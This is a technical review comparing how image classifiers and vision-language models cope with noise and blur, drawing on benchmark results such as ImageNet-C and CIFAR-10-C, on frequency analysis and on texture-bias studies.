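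### Noise injected into hidden units

Preble and colleagues tested whether random changes inside a network can prepare it for systematic changes in the image, rather than trying to average out a corruption. They trained their clothing classifier, which has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, on Fashion-MNIST.

They then compared the activations in the second convolutional layer for clean and corrupted versions of each training picture. They used the differences to compute a covariance matrix, which records how much the corruption's effect varies in each unit and how the effects in different units vary together. They froze the network up to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures while adding Gaussian noise to the layer's activations. This retraining averages over many random draws of the noise, because the later layers have to classify the pictures correctly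 whichever draw is added.

The injected noise was of three kinds, all with the same total strength. The first had the full covariance of the corruption's effect, the second matched only the variance in each unit, with no correlations, and the third was independent and equally strong in every unit. The table gives the accuracy on images with corruptions of severity 4, averaged over ten runs.

| Corruption | Full covariance | Variances only | Equal and independent | No injected noise |
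|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Impulse noise | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Brightness | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Contrast | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Only noise with the right correlations helped against motion blur, which supports the idea that blur shifts many units together. Later layers can average out much of the independent noise, so training with it may do little to prepare them for shifts that units share.

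The rows for Gaussian and impulse noise support the argument less. Independent injected noise helped somewhat there, but noise with the full covariance helped much more. Pixel noise therefore also seems to change hidden units in a correlated way, as expected when many units receive input from the same pixels.

A covariance matrix describes only the variation around the average shift. The shift is fixed for a given picture and blur kernel, but it varies between pictures and with the direction of the blur. The gain under motion blur therefore came from preparing the network for that variation. The experiment does not show how much of the original damage came from the variation and how much from the average shift.

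Without injected noise, this network's accuracy was 0.30 under motion blur and 0.59 under Gaussian noise. This agrees with the averaging argument's conclusion, but the two corruptions are not necessarily equal in size at severity 4. Preble and colleagues also excluded Gaussian blur, which spreads each pixel equally in all directions, because it hardly affected their models, so the large effect of motion blur is not evidence about blur in general.

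At the highest strengths, injected noise built from one corruption usually gave little or no protection against another, and noise built from motion blur was among the most specific. The main exceptions were Gaussian and impulse noise, since noise built from either helped against both. The network seems to have learned to ignore particular patterns of change, because a benefit that came simply from better averaging should have carried over more widely. The researchers could supply those patterns only because they had both the clean and the corrupted version of each training picture. Stronger injected noise also lowered accuracy on clean images.

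Preble and colleagues applied the same method to a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, adding the noise after its first block. The transformer classified more than 98% of clean images correctly before they injected any noise. Full-covariance noise again worked better than independent noise at the best noise strengths. These tests used only adversarial attacks, so they do not show whether correlated noise would protect a transformer from motion blur.

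Monte Carlo dropout also uses averaging when a network makes its predictions. It runs the same picture through the network several times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and averages the answers. Abe and colleagues found that it gave no more protection on unfamiliar images than would be expected from its accuracy on clean images.

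## Which spatial frequencies blur removes and noise adds

Noise injected into a network's hidden units protected it against motion blur only if the noise was correlated in the right way. Spatial frequency compactly describes the pattern of changes to the image itself. Researchers can use it to identify which details a corruption damages, then test whether a network depends on them.

### An image as a sum of waves

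Any row of pixels equals a constant plus a sum of cosine waves. A wave with frequency f completes f cycles per pixel, so it repeats every 1/f pixels. The finest wave that pixels can show alternates between light and dark, with a period of two pixels. In a two-dimensional image each wave also has a direction and looks like a set of soft, evenly spaced stripes:

a cos(2π(ux + vy) + φ)

Here x and y give the pixel's position, u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, a is the amplitude, and the phase φ determines where the stripes fall. The Fourier transform finds the amplitude and phase of every wave, and adding all the waves restores the image exactly. The image's spectrum is the set of amplitudes, without the phases. Broad shading consists of waves with long periods, fine texture consists of waves with short periods, and a sharp edge contains both.

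Averaging neighbouring points of a cosine gives another cosine of the same frequency. Apart from effects at the image's borders, blur therefore only multiplies each wave by a factor H. For a symmetric kernel k,

H(f) = Σⱼ kⱼ cos(2πfj).

Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, H always lies between −1 and 1, so blur never strengthens a wave.

For straight motion blur with L equal weights, the sum comes to

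H(f) = sin(πLf) / (L sin(πf)) ≈ sin(πLf) / (πLf),

where f is the wave's frequency along the direction of motion. The approximation, which is good for small f, is called a sinc function. The factor is 1 at f = 0 and falls to zero at f = 1/L. It then becomes negative, which swaps light and dark stripes, and continues in smaller ripples with further zeros at 2/L, 3/L and so on. This is why, in the earlier striped image, a four-pixel blur erased the stripes and a five-pixel blur reversed them.

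Motion blur does not weaken a wave whose stripes run parallel to the motion, because the wave does not vary in that direction. Defocus and Gaussian blur weaken waves in every direction. Defocus with an ideal disk of diameter D multiplies the amplitude of a wave with spatial frequency f by 2J₁(πDf)/(πDf), where J₁ is a Bessel function. This factor first reaches zero at about f = 1.22/D. Gaussian blur with standard deviation s multiplies the amplitude by exp(−2π²s²f²), which never reaches zero but soon becomes tiny as f increases.

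| Period of the wave | 9-pixel motion blur, along the motion | Same blur, across the motion | Defocus, 9-pixel disk | Gaussian blur, s = 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.70 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 10 pixels | 0.11 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 4 pixels | 0.11 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

This motion blur preserves at least half the amplitude of about 13% of the spatial frequencies an image can contain, compared with about 2% for the defocus blur and 3% for the Gaussian blur. A motion-blurred picture therefore keeps some very fine detail, but only in one direction.

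### What white noise adds

Noise that is independent and equally strong at every pixel is called white because, before clipping, it has the same expected energy (squared amplitude) at every frequency. About 80% of the possible waves in an image are fine ones, with periods shorter than four pixels, so about 80% of the noise's energy is in those waves.

Natural photographs have little energy at high spatial frequencies. As a rule of thumb, the amplitude of their waves is proportional to the period. If a wave with a period of 100 pixels is ten times as strong as the noise, one with a period of 10 pixels is as strong as the noise, and one with a period of two pixels is a fifth as strong as the noise.

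Blur and white noise therefore both damage fine detail. Blur changes each wave by (H − 1) times the wave's own amplitude, so it removes little at frequencies where a photograph has little energy. Noise can add a false pattern at those frequencies that is much stronger than the detail it hides.

### Testing a network one wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured which frequencies matter to a network. They added a single wave, scaled to a fixed norm and given a random sign, to test images, treating each colour channel separately. They repeated this for every frequency and direction and plotted the error rates in what they called a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

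A Wide ResNet trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were both highly sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies. According to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), people recognise ImageNet objects using a band only one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), while networks use much wider bands, which makes them vulnerable to noise that doesn't affect people.

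One reason may be that images contain useful information at many frequencies. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures, accuracy stayed above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were kept, leaving little more than blobs of colour. With only high frequencies, accuracy was about 50%, although people could hardly see anything in those pictures.

The CIFAR-10 heat map shows that training on Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. The researchers also trained networks with a filter in front that removed either the high or the low frequencies. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

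| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise in training | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 64.5% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 74.9% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 86.1% | 72.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
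| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

The low-pass filter removed 78% of the waves but lowered accuracy on clean images by only four points. It raised accuracy under all three blurs, presumably because the training images already lacked much of what blur removes. Accuracy fell under fog and contrast corruptions, as expected if the network now depended on the frequencies they change most.

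Training on noise also made the network rely more on low frequencies, yet its accuracy under motion blur fell by almost four points. The frequencies a network relies on therefore aren't enough to predict how it will handle motion blur. They also don't fully explain the result for contrast. Lowering the contrast weakens every wave by the same proportion, and δ is mostly low-frequency only because photographs are. Training on noise may also have made the network ignore faint patterns, and low contrast makes all patterns faint.

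Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the frequency bias without changing the training images. They added a training term that rewards the network when its gradients with respect to the pixels vary slowly across the image. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy improved for 14 of 19 corruptions, fell from 75.1% to 73.5% for contrast, and was nearly unchanged for fog. Changing the frequency bias therefore affected robustness, but the trade-off was far milder than after training on noise.

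In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) avoided the loss of accuracy on fog that training on noise can cause by adding noise only to a random square of each training image. Their networks became less sensitive to high-frequency noise but could still use fine detail.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

Yin and colleagues used fog to test whether training on low-frequency noise protects a network against low-frequency corruptions, as it should if only frequency mattered. They measured how much fog typically changes an image at each frequency and generated random noise with matching strengths. They then trained a network on images with this "fog noise" and tested it on the benchmark's fog.

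| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

At severity 5, the training raised the error rate on fog images from 26% to 54%. A general loss of accuracy can explain only a small part of this increase, because the error rate rose by just five points at severity 1. The network got worse at recognising objects in fog even though its heat map showed that it had become more resistant to low-frequency waves, as intended.

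Yin and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. The fog formula given earlier points to a further reason. If p is the random cloud and c the strength of the fog, the corruption difference is

δ = c(p − x) / (1 + c).

The change fog makes to a picture x includes −x, a negative copy of the picture, which is why fog makes everything paler. Fog noise has no such component, so training a network on it adds random clouds to the pictures but leaves their contrast intact, and the network isn't trained on faded pictures.

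A spectrum gives the strength of each wave but not its phase, so it cannot show whether a change lines up with the picture. Blur subtracts part of the picture's own pattern, whereas random noise with the same spectrum would strengthen some of the picture's waves and weaken others. Even when random noise and a structured corruption have the same spectrum, a network's response to one is therefore a poor guide to its response to the other.

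Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, had more success with low-frequency corruptions, which they take to include fog. They trained a network on pictures with altered contrast, which changes the waves already in each picture and adds no random ones. Their result fits the explanation from fading, although they also trained on other kinds of altered images.

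### Do networks fail on blur because they rely on texture?

A popular explanation for why blur harms classifiers is that networks recognise objects by their surface texture, which blur wipes out. It goes back to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). They used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 only 22%.

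To change the network's preference for texture, they retrained it on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The share of shape answers rose to 81%. Corruption Error fell from 79.8 to 71.2 for Gaussian noise, but rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 78.0 to 79.7 for motion blur. If reliance on texture caused the failures on blur, the blur errors should have fallen. Part of the rise reflects lower accuracy on clean images, which dropped from 76% to 60%, but noise errors fell despite that drop.

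Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contained too much fine detail and that the network learned to rely on sharp edges. Shape depends on edges, which blur also softens. Similarly, in *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained to rely on edges had an advantage mainly against high-frequency noise. The advantage was smaller against noise at the low and middle frequencies that the network needed to find edges.

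Training on ordinary and repainted pictures together lowered the Corruption Error for Gaussian noise, defocus and motion blur to between 66 and 70. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) examined whether relying more on shape was responsible for such gains. Networks were trained on 20 ImageNet classes using ordinary pictures, line drawings of the edges, or repainted pictures, and then trained further with ordinary pictures included. On 100 images with conflicting shape and texture, the network first trained on edges answered by shape 46 times and the ordinary network 11 times. The edge-trained network's accuracy under Gaussian blur was hardly better, at 44.5% against 43.0%, and its average over 15 corruptions was slightly worse.

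Mummadi and colleagues trained their most robust network on ordinary photographs blended with repainted edge drawings, and it gave only 22 shape answers. They conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the preference for shape is a by-product.

The original claim about texture is also in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that testing a network on pictures with two conflicting cues shows which cue influences its answer more, but the network may still recognise an ordinary picture without that cue. They removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed surfaces but kept strong edges. It kept only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but destroys local shape. The filter removed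 only about half of the texture by their measure, so the test may understate how much the network relies on texture.

They also found that Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels left about 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape. A network that fails on blurred pictures may therefore be missing either the texture or the shape.

Networks don't necessarily use fine detail, even when texture defines the classes. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks to recognise things such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. The networks relied mostly on a few very low frequencies, which carry features such as background shading, although higher frequencies were more informative. The mildest Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C therefore reduced their accuracy only slightly, while the mildest fog reduced it by as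 much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, cites the texture explanation as a reason to expect blur to harm models that answer questions about pictures. On 100 pictures that both of Erol's models had handled correctly, a moderate Gaussian blur lowered each model's accuracy by only three percentage points. This small test gives the explanation little support.

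### Transformers and image-text models

Yin and colleagues studied convolutional networks, and transformers may treat frequencies differently. *Beyond Compression* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high frequencies from layer to layer. Training also affects how a model treats frequencies. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that in a version of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial changes, the first layer strengthened low frequencies and suppressed high ones. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trained a DINOv2 transformer on a frequency-based schedule. Its heat map showed far fewer errors at low to middle frequencies but more in the middle-to-high range, so transformers can also face trade-offs between frequencies.

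In models that answer questions about images, the question influences which frequencies matter. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the words of a question attend to each patch of the image in Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. They then compared the spectrum of this attention map with the spectrum of the corruption. The probability the model gave the correct answer changed most when the two spectra overlapped. High-frequency corruptions had the smallest effect in three of four test runs, which Bucarelli and colleagues present as a challenge to the view that vision models handle fine noise worst.

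The disagreement with Yin and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Yin and colleagues added waves of equal strength at every frequency, whereas the newer study used ready-made corruptions, whose high-frequency changes may have been weaker. Much of what earlier work calls high frequency also counts as middle frequency in the newer study. Finally, an attention map of 12 × 16 patches cannot show any pattern finer than two patches.

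In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed models faint patterns of different frequencies and asked whether a pattern was visible. They then altered photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, either by adding random noise in one frequency band or by weakening the photographs' own content in that band, and controlled for the size of the change. For the two InternVL3 models whose results they report in detail, both changes did the most harm at the frequencies where the model detected patterns best.

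At equal pixel error, adding noise lowered accuracy more than weakening a frequency band did, which is the opposite of what the averaging argument predicts. The comparison is close to a direct test of that argument, because the noise is random while the weakening, like blur, depends on the picture and subtracts part of it. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues note that the noise covers the whole image evenly and is also easier for people to see. Weakening a band mostly changes areas that already have detail and leaves a clear sky almost untouched. The test covered only two related models and weakened one band at a time, whereas real motion blur affects many frequencies at once and can reverse some of them.

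## Benchmark results for classifiers

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues controlled for the size of the change when comparing blur and noise, but most comparisons use the same severity number on a benchmark. Which one looks worse can depend on this choice. The averaging argument applies to changes of equal size because it concerns how much of a change remains inside the network. Someone choosing a shutter speed needs a different comparison, made in the same light. Halving the exposure time halves the length of a motion blur but also halves the number of photons, which makes shot noise √2 times as strong relative to the signal.

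The ranking of corruptions by harm can also depend on the measure. For a single network, accuracy on corrupted images and the drop from its accuracy on clean images always give the same ranking. Errors relative to another network's may give a different ranking, and the best-known benchmark reports these relative errors.

### ImageNet-C and the Corruption Error

ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation set, one for each of 15 corruptions at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the benchmark measures how networks handle unfamiliar ones. They also supply four extra corruptions for developing methods (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which is why some studies report 19. Their CIFAR-10-C and Mu and Gilmer's MNIST-C apply the same idea to smaller images. The ImageNet-C files are lightly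 compressed JPEGs, so even the "Gaussian noise" images contain some JPEG compression.

Written out for a corruption c, the Corruption Error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where Eₛ is the tested network's error rate on c at severity s and Aₛ is AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object's class more often than a change in brightness does. Without the division, the hardest corruptions would dominate the average over all 15.

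Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also removes the information needed to rank the corruptions by how harmful they are. AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption, however many errors it makes. ResNet-50 scores 80, 82 and 83 for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and 75, 89, 78 and 80 for defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur. It therefore makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet under Gaussian noise and 78% as many under motion blur. If AlexNet got 90% of the noisy pictures and 80% of the blurred ones wrong, ResNet-50's error rates would be 72% and 62%, and noise would be more harmful. If AlexNet's rates were swapped, ResNet-50's would be 64% and 70%, and blur would be more harmful.

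ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet by nearly the same amount for noise and blur, with scores averaging 82 across three types of noise and about 81 across four types of blur. It improved much more on brightness (57) and fog (66). Some networks with better clean accuracy than AlexNet hardly improved on certain corruptions. VGG-11 misclassifies 31.0% of clean photographs, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, but it does about as well as AlexNet on impulse noise (100) and frosted-glass blur (99), and worse on pixelation (107).

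The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the plain error rates. ResNet-50 has a mean Corruption Error of 76.7 and a relative mean Corruption Error of 105.0. If each average of ratios is treated as a ratio of averages, these scores and both networks' clean errors imply that AlexNet misclassifies about 77% of corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 59%. The estimate covers all 15 corruptions together and does not give separate rates for noise and blur.

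Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure how often a small change to an image flips a network's answer. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames. For noise, they compare the answer on each noisy frame with the answer on the clean picture, but for motion blur they compare it with the answer on the previous frame. The two flip rates therefore measure different things, so they can't be used to rank noise against motion blur either.

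### What the severity numbers measure

In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much each ImageNet-C corruption changes a picture. They applied the corruptions to photographs from COCO, a dataset for testing object detectors, and compared each result with the original in three ways.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, depends only on the size of the pixel changes. For pixel values from 0 to 1 it is

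PSNR = −20 log₁₀(RMS change),

in decibels, so 20 dB corresponds to an RMS change of 0.1, and a lower PSNR means a larger change. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the two pictures window by window. In each window, it checks whether the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark agree, and it equals 1 for identical pictures. Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so that higher values mean more damage. The third measure is LPIPS, the activation-based distance that Kireev and colleagues also used.

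| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Motion blur, PSNR (dB) | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| Gaussian noise, RMS change | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Motion blur, RMS change | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian noise, LPIPS | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Motion blur, LPIPS | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
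| Gaussian noise, 1 − SSIM | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.067 |
| Motion blur, 1 − SSIM | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.055 |

The RMS rows follow from the PSNR rows by the formula. At severity 1, the noise changes the pixels about 1.2 times as much as the blur does. At severity 5, it changes them about 2.5 times as much, even though clipping reduces the noise's RMS change from 0.38 to 0.29. A network that does worse under noise than under motion blur at severity 5 may therefore do so only because the noise changes the images much more.

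In the table, motion blur at severity 4 and Gaussian noise at severity 2 have almost the same PSNR (19.1 and 19.0 dB) and LPIPS (0.424 and 0.419).

SSIM gives a different order, with motion blur as the larger distortion at severities 1 to 4, but these SSIM values are hard to trust. The strongest Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C has a PSNR of 20.8 dB and a 1 − SSIM of 0.032. Becker and colleagues also measured a Gaussian blur from another software package. Its PSNR of 21.3 dB and its LPIPS are similar, but its 1 − SSIM is 0.393, twelve times as high. The two sets of SSIM values appear to be on different scales, and the ImageNet-C values may be a poor measure of lost structure.

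Severity levels are even less comparable across packages than within one. The strongest motion blur in a package that researchers use to study perceived image quality has the same PSNR, 23.8 dB, as the mildest motion blur in ImageNet-C. Even within ImageNet-C, a higher severity level doesn't always mean more distortion. The elastic distortion has a PSNR of 12.8 dB at severity 2 and 18.7 dB at severity 3, so severity 2 changes the pixels about twice as much.

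None of the three measures is a neutral standard for comparing harm. By PSNR, the strongest brightness change (9.4 dB) is a larger distortion than the strongest Gaussian noise, although brightness changes reduce most photo classifiers' accuracy only slightly. LPIPS, by contrast, already includes a network's response, so using it to match noise and blur in a test of the averaging argument would hide any difference in how well the network's hidden units cancel them. Matching by RMS change avoids this problem and corresponds to the equal-length comparison in the theory of weighted sums. Becker and colleagues present their measurements as descriptions of distortion, not predictions of how much a network's performance will decline.

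### Early studies

Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. The noise had standard deviations from 10 to 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.04 to 0.39 of the full range, which roughly covers the ImageNet-C levels. The blur was Gaussian, with standard deviations from one to nine pixels. Accuracy fell steeply under both. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly under noise than the two shallower networks. Dodge and Karam suggest that greater depth leaves more room to learn features that noise does not affect.

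Their Persian cat example illustrates how hard it is to choose equal amounts of blur and noise. VGG-16 classified the cat as a toy poodle after a Gaussian blur of two pixels, and as a chow-chow after noise with a variance of 50. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, about a third of the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The networks were much more robust to low contrast and to JPEG compression, where accuracy began to fall only at quality settings below 10 out of 100. Both corruptions depend on the picture's content, as blur does, so structure alone does not make a corruption harmful.

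Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared motion blur, defocus blur and Gaussian noise, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The number was the kernel size in pixels for motion blur, the disk radius in pixels for defocus, and the standard deviation in pixel values (0 to 255) for noise. On handwritten digits, defocus raised a small network's error rate considerably, while motion blur and noise had little effect.

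The common scale makes the noise much milder than the blur. A disk with a radius of four pixels covers almost a third of the width of a 28-pixel digit image, while noise with a standard deviation of four grey levels has an RMS change of 0.016, a fifth of the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The experiment is more informative about how the two blurs compare. Motion blur has a milder effect than defocus blur at the same setting, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the smaller area it covers.

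On CIFAR-10, all three corruptions raised the error rate significantly. This is surprising for such weak noise, and it suggests that either the network was very sensitive or the noise was stronger than stated. Zhou and colleagues also found that both kinds of blur smoothed the activation maps of the network's last convolutional layer, which they interpret as a loss of edges and texture. This fits the idea that blur weakens many hidden units together, although they did not publish the same measurement for noise.

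Combining all three corruptions at random strengths on ImageNet photographs raised AlexNet's error rate from 42.9% to 53.1%. If the noise was as weak as stated, most of this increase probably came from the blurs.

Directional blur can lower accuracy far more than that. In *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018) applied straight-line blur to photographs from Caltech-256, which has 257 classes. The table shows the accuracy of two networks trained on clear images.

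| Blur length in pixels | 0 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 81.0% | 45.1% | 31.2% | 22.6% | 16.6% | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| AlexNet | 71.7% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 20.2% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 10.4% |

The first level of blur lowered VGGNet-16's accuracy by 36 percentage points. Its lead over AlexNet shrank from 9.3 points on clear images to 0.8 at the longest blur. Under artificial haze, by contrast, VGGNet-16 kept its lead, reaching 33.0% at the densest level while AlexNet reached 21.7%. The newer VGGNet-16's better features evidently helped little once the blur was long enough, but they still helped under haze.

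Pei and colleagues increased the angle of the blur from 15° to 40° as they increased its length, so length alone may not explain the decline. They did not test noise separately, so their results show how harmful directional blur can be, but not whether noise of equal size would have been worse.

### Comparisons with people

Classifiers can also be compared with people. If a corruption lowers a network's accuracy much more than a person's, the picture still contains enough information to recognise the object, and the network is failing to use it.

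In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues compared human observers with three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, using 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 laboratory trials. Observers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories such as "dog" or "car". The networks had to choose from the same 16.

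People were more accurate than the networks under both noise and blur, and by a larger margin than under reduced contrast. The noise was drawn independently for each pixel from a uniform distribution, and the blur was Gaussian. Before adding noise, the researchers converted each picture to grey and cut its contrast to 30%, so a given amount of noise hid more of the picture than it would have in an ordinary photograph.

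The pattern of wrong answers is also relevant to the averaging argument. As the distortions grew stronger, people continued to spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the answers of all three networks became increasingly concentrated in a few. This suggests that the distortions, including noise, also push a network's scores in consistent directions, since random changes alone might be expected to scatter its mistakes. The upward shift that noise causes after a rectifier could contribute to this, but Geirhos and colleagues did not test that explanation.

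Jang, McCormack and Tong (2020) compared two kinds of noise in *Noise-robust recognition of objects by humans and deep neural networks*. Popular networks were unusually vulnerable to white noise and less impaired by noise correlated across neighbouring pixels, a pattern that people did not show.

This result fits poorly with the claim that networks average noise away. Averaging over pixels cancels independent noise better than noise that neighbouring pixels share, so it should protect networks best against white noise, but they were unusually vulnerable to it. The sensitivity to high spatial frequencies that Yin and colleagues measured could explain this, because smoothly varying noise has little energy at those frequencies. White noise would harm a network that relies on fine detail more than smooth noise would, even if much of the white noise cancelled.

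### Results from 2025 and 2026

A recent plant-disease classifier is far more vulnerable to strong noise than to strong blur. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network with about 290,000 parameters on photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants from Bangladesh. The network correctly classified 99.57% of clean test pictures into 12 healthy or diseased classes. They then applied five corruptions at five severities that they defined themselves.

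Gaussian blur left accuracy above 90% up to severity 4 and lowered it to 64.1% at severity 5. Noise had little effect at severity 2, but accuracy fell from 97.1% there to 67.3% at severity 3 and 20.2% at severity 5. Mandal and colleagues did not match the size of the changes made by blur and noise, so stronger noise may explain part of this gap. They suggest that moderate blur leaves the texture of the diseased areas intact, and that the training data did not include strong sensor noise.

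Brightening the plant photographs did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 43 percentage points on average over the five severities, compared with 9 for blur. Mandal and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the photographs, which all came from a setup with controlled lighting. In other tests, ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet more for brightness than for any other corruption, and brightening hardly lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues tested. So although the plant result seems to support the averaging argument, because a change in brightness is as systematic as a corruption can be, how much a systematic change hurts depends heavily on whether the training pictures varied in the same way.

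*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a property of a picture can be located in a model's final representation, or embedding, and removed. It studied three large pretrained models: DINOv2, and two trained on pictures with text, CLIP and SigLIP. A small added classifier predicts the class from the embedding. For ImageNet-C, the property was the corruption itself, and the study concentrated on ten classes and on the corruptions that did the most damage.

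One of their methods averages the representations of 500 corrupted pictures, subtracts the average for the clean versions of the same pictures, and treats the difference as the direction of the corruption. With SigLIP, a picture's position along this direction alone distinguished corrupted pictures from clean ones with an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum, for both frosted-glass blur and shot noise.

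Noise here shifts the final-layer representations of different pictures in a common direction, much as blur does. This should not happen if the network averaged zero-mean noise away. The shift could come from the rectifier, which changes the mean of the noise, or from the darkening that clipping causes under strong shot noise.

This common shift may not cause most of the errors. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the direction from each corrupted picture's representation and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. The simple method recovered about 9% of the loss under frosted-glass blur and 4% under shot noise, though the shot-noise figure is within the margin of error of zero. The best result of any method was 19% for the blur and 7% for the noise. The test probably understates the role of the shift, because it sets the component along that direction to zero instead of restoring its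 clean value, but it still gives little reason to think that a single shared shift explains the damage from either corruption.

The design of an image-text model also affects how it handles blur. Erol describes a comparison of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the architecture of the image encoder. In Erol's own blur test, the larger model's three-point loss seems to come from storing its weights in four bits instead of sixteen. The test used 100 pictures, so the loss amounts to three answers and is a hint at best. It does show that results for the same model can depend on how it has been prepared for use.

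Erol also cites work on CLIP in which corruptions made the embeddings of different pictures more alike, both within and between classes, and more so at higher severities. When classes move closer together, a smaller additional change is enough to move an image across a decision boundary. That mechanism would make a corruption harmful even if its pixel changes did not accumulate in one direction.

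### Where noise is worse and where blur is worse

The table collects plain accuracies for cases in which researchers tested the same network under both noise and blur.

| Network and images | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C, average of five severities (Kireev and colleagues) | 47.1% (Gaussian) | 79.1% (motion) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C, average of five severities (Yin and colleagues) | 67.7% (shot) | 80.8% (motion) |
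| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits (Izmailov and colleagues) | 70.6% (Gaussian) | 86.7% (motion) |
| AgroVisNet, plant photographs, severity 5 (Mandal and colleagues) | 20.2% (additive) | 64.1% (Gaussian) |
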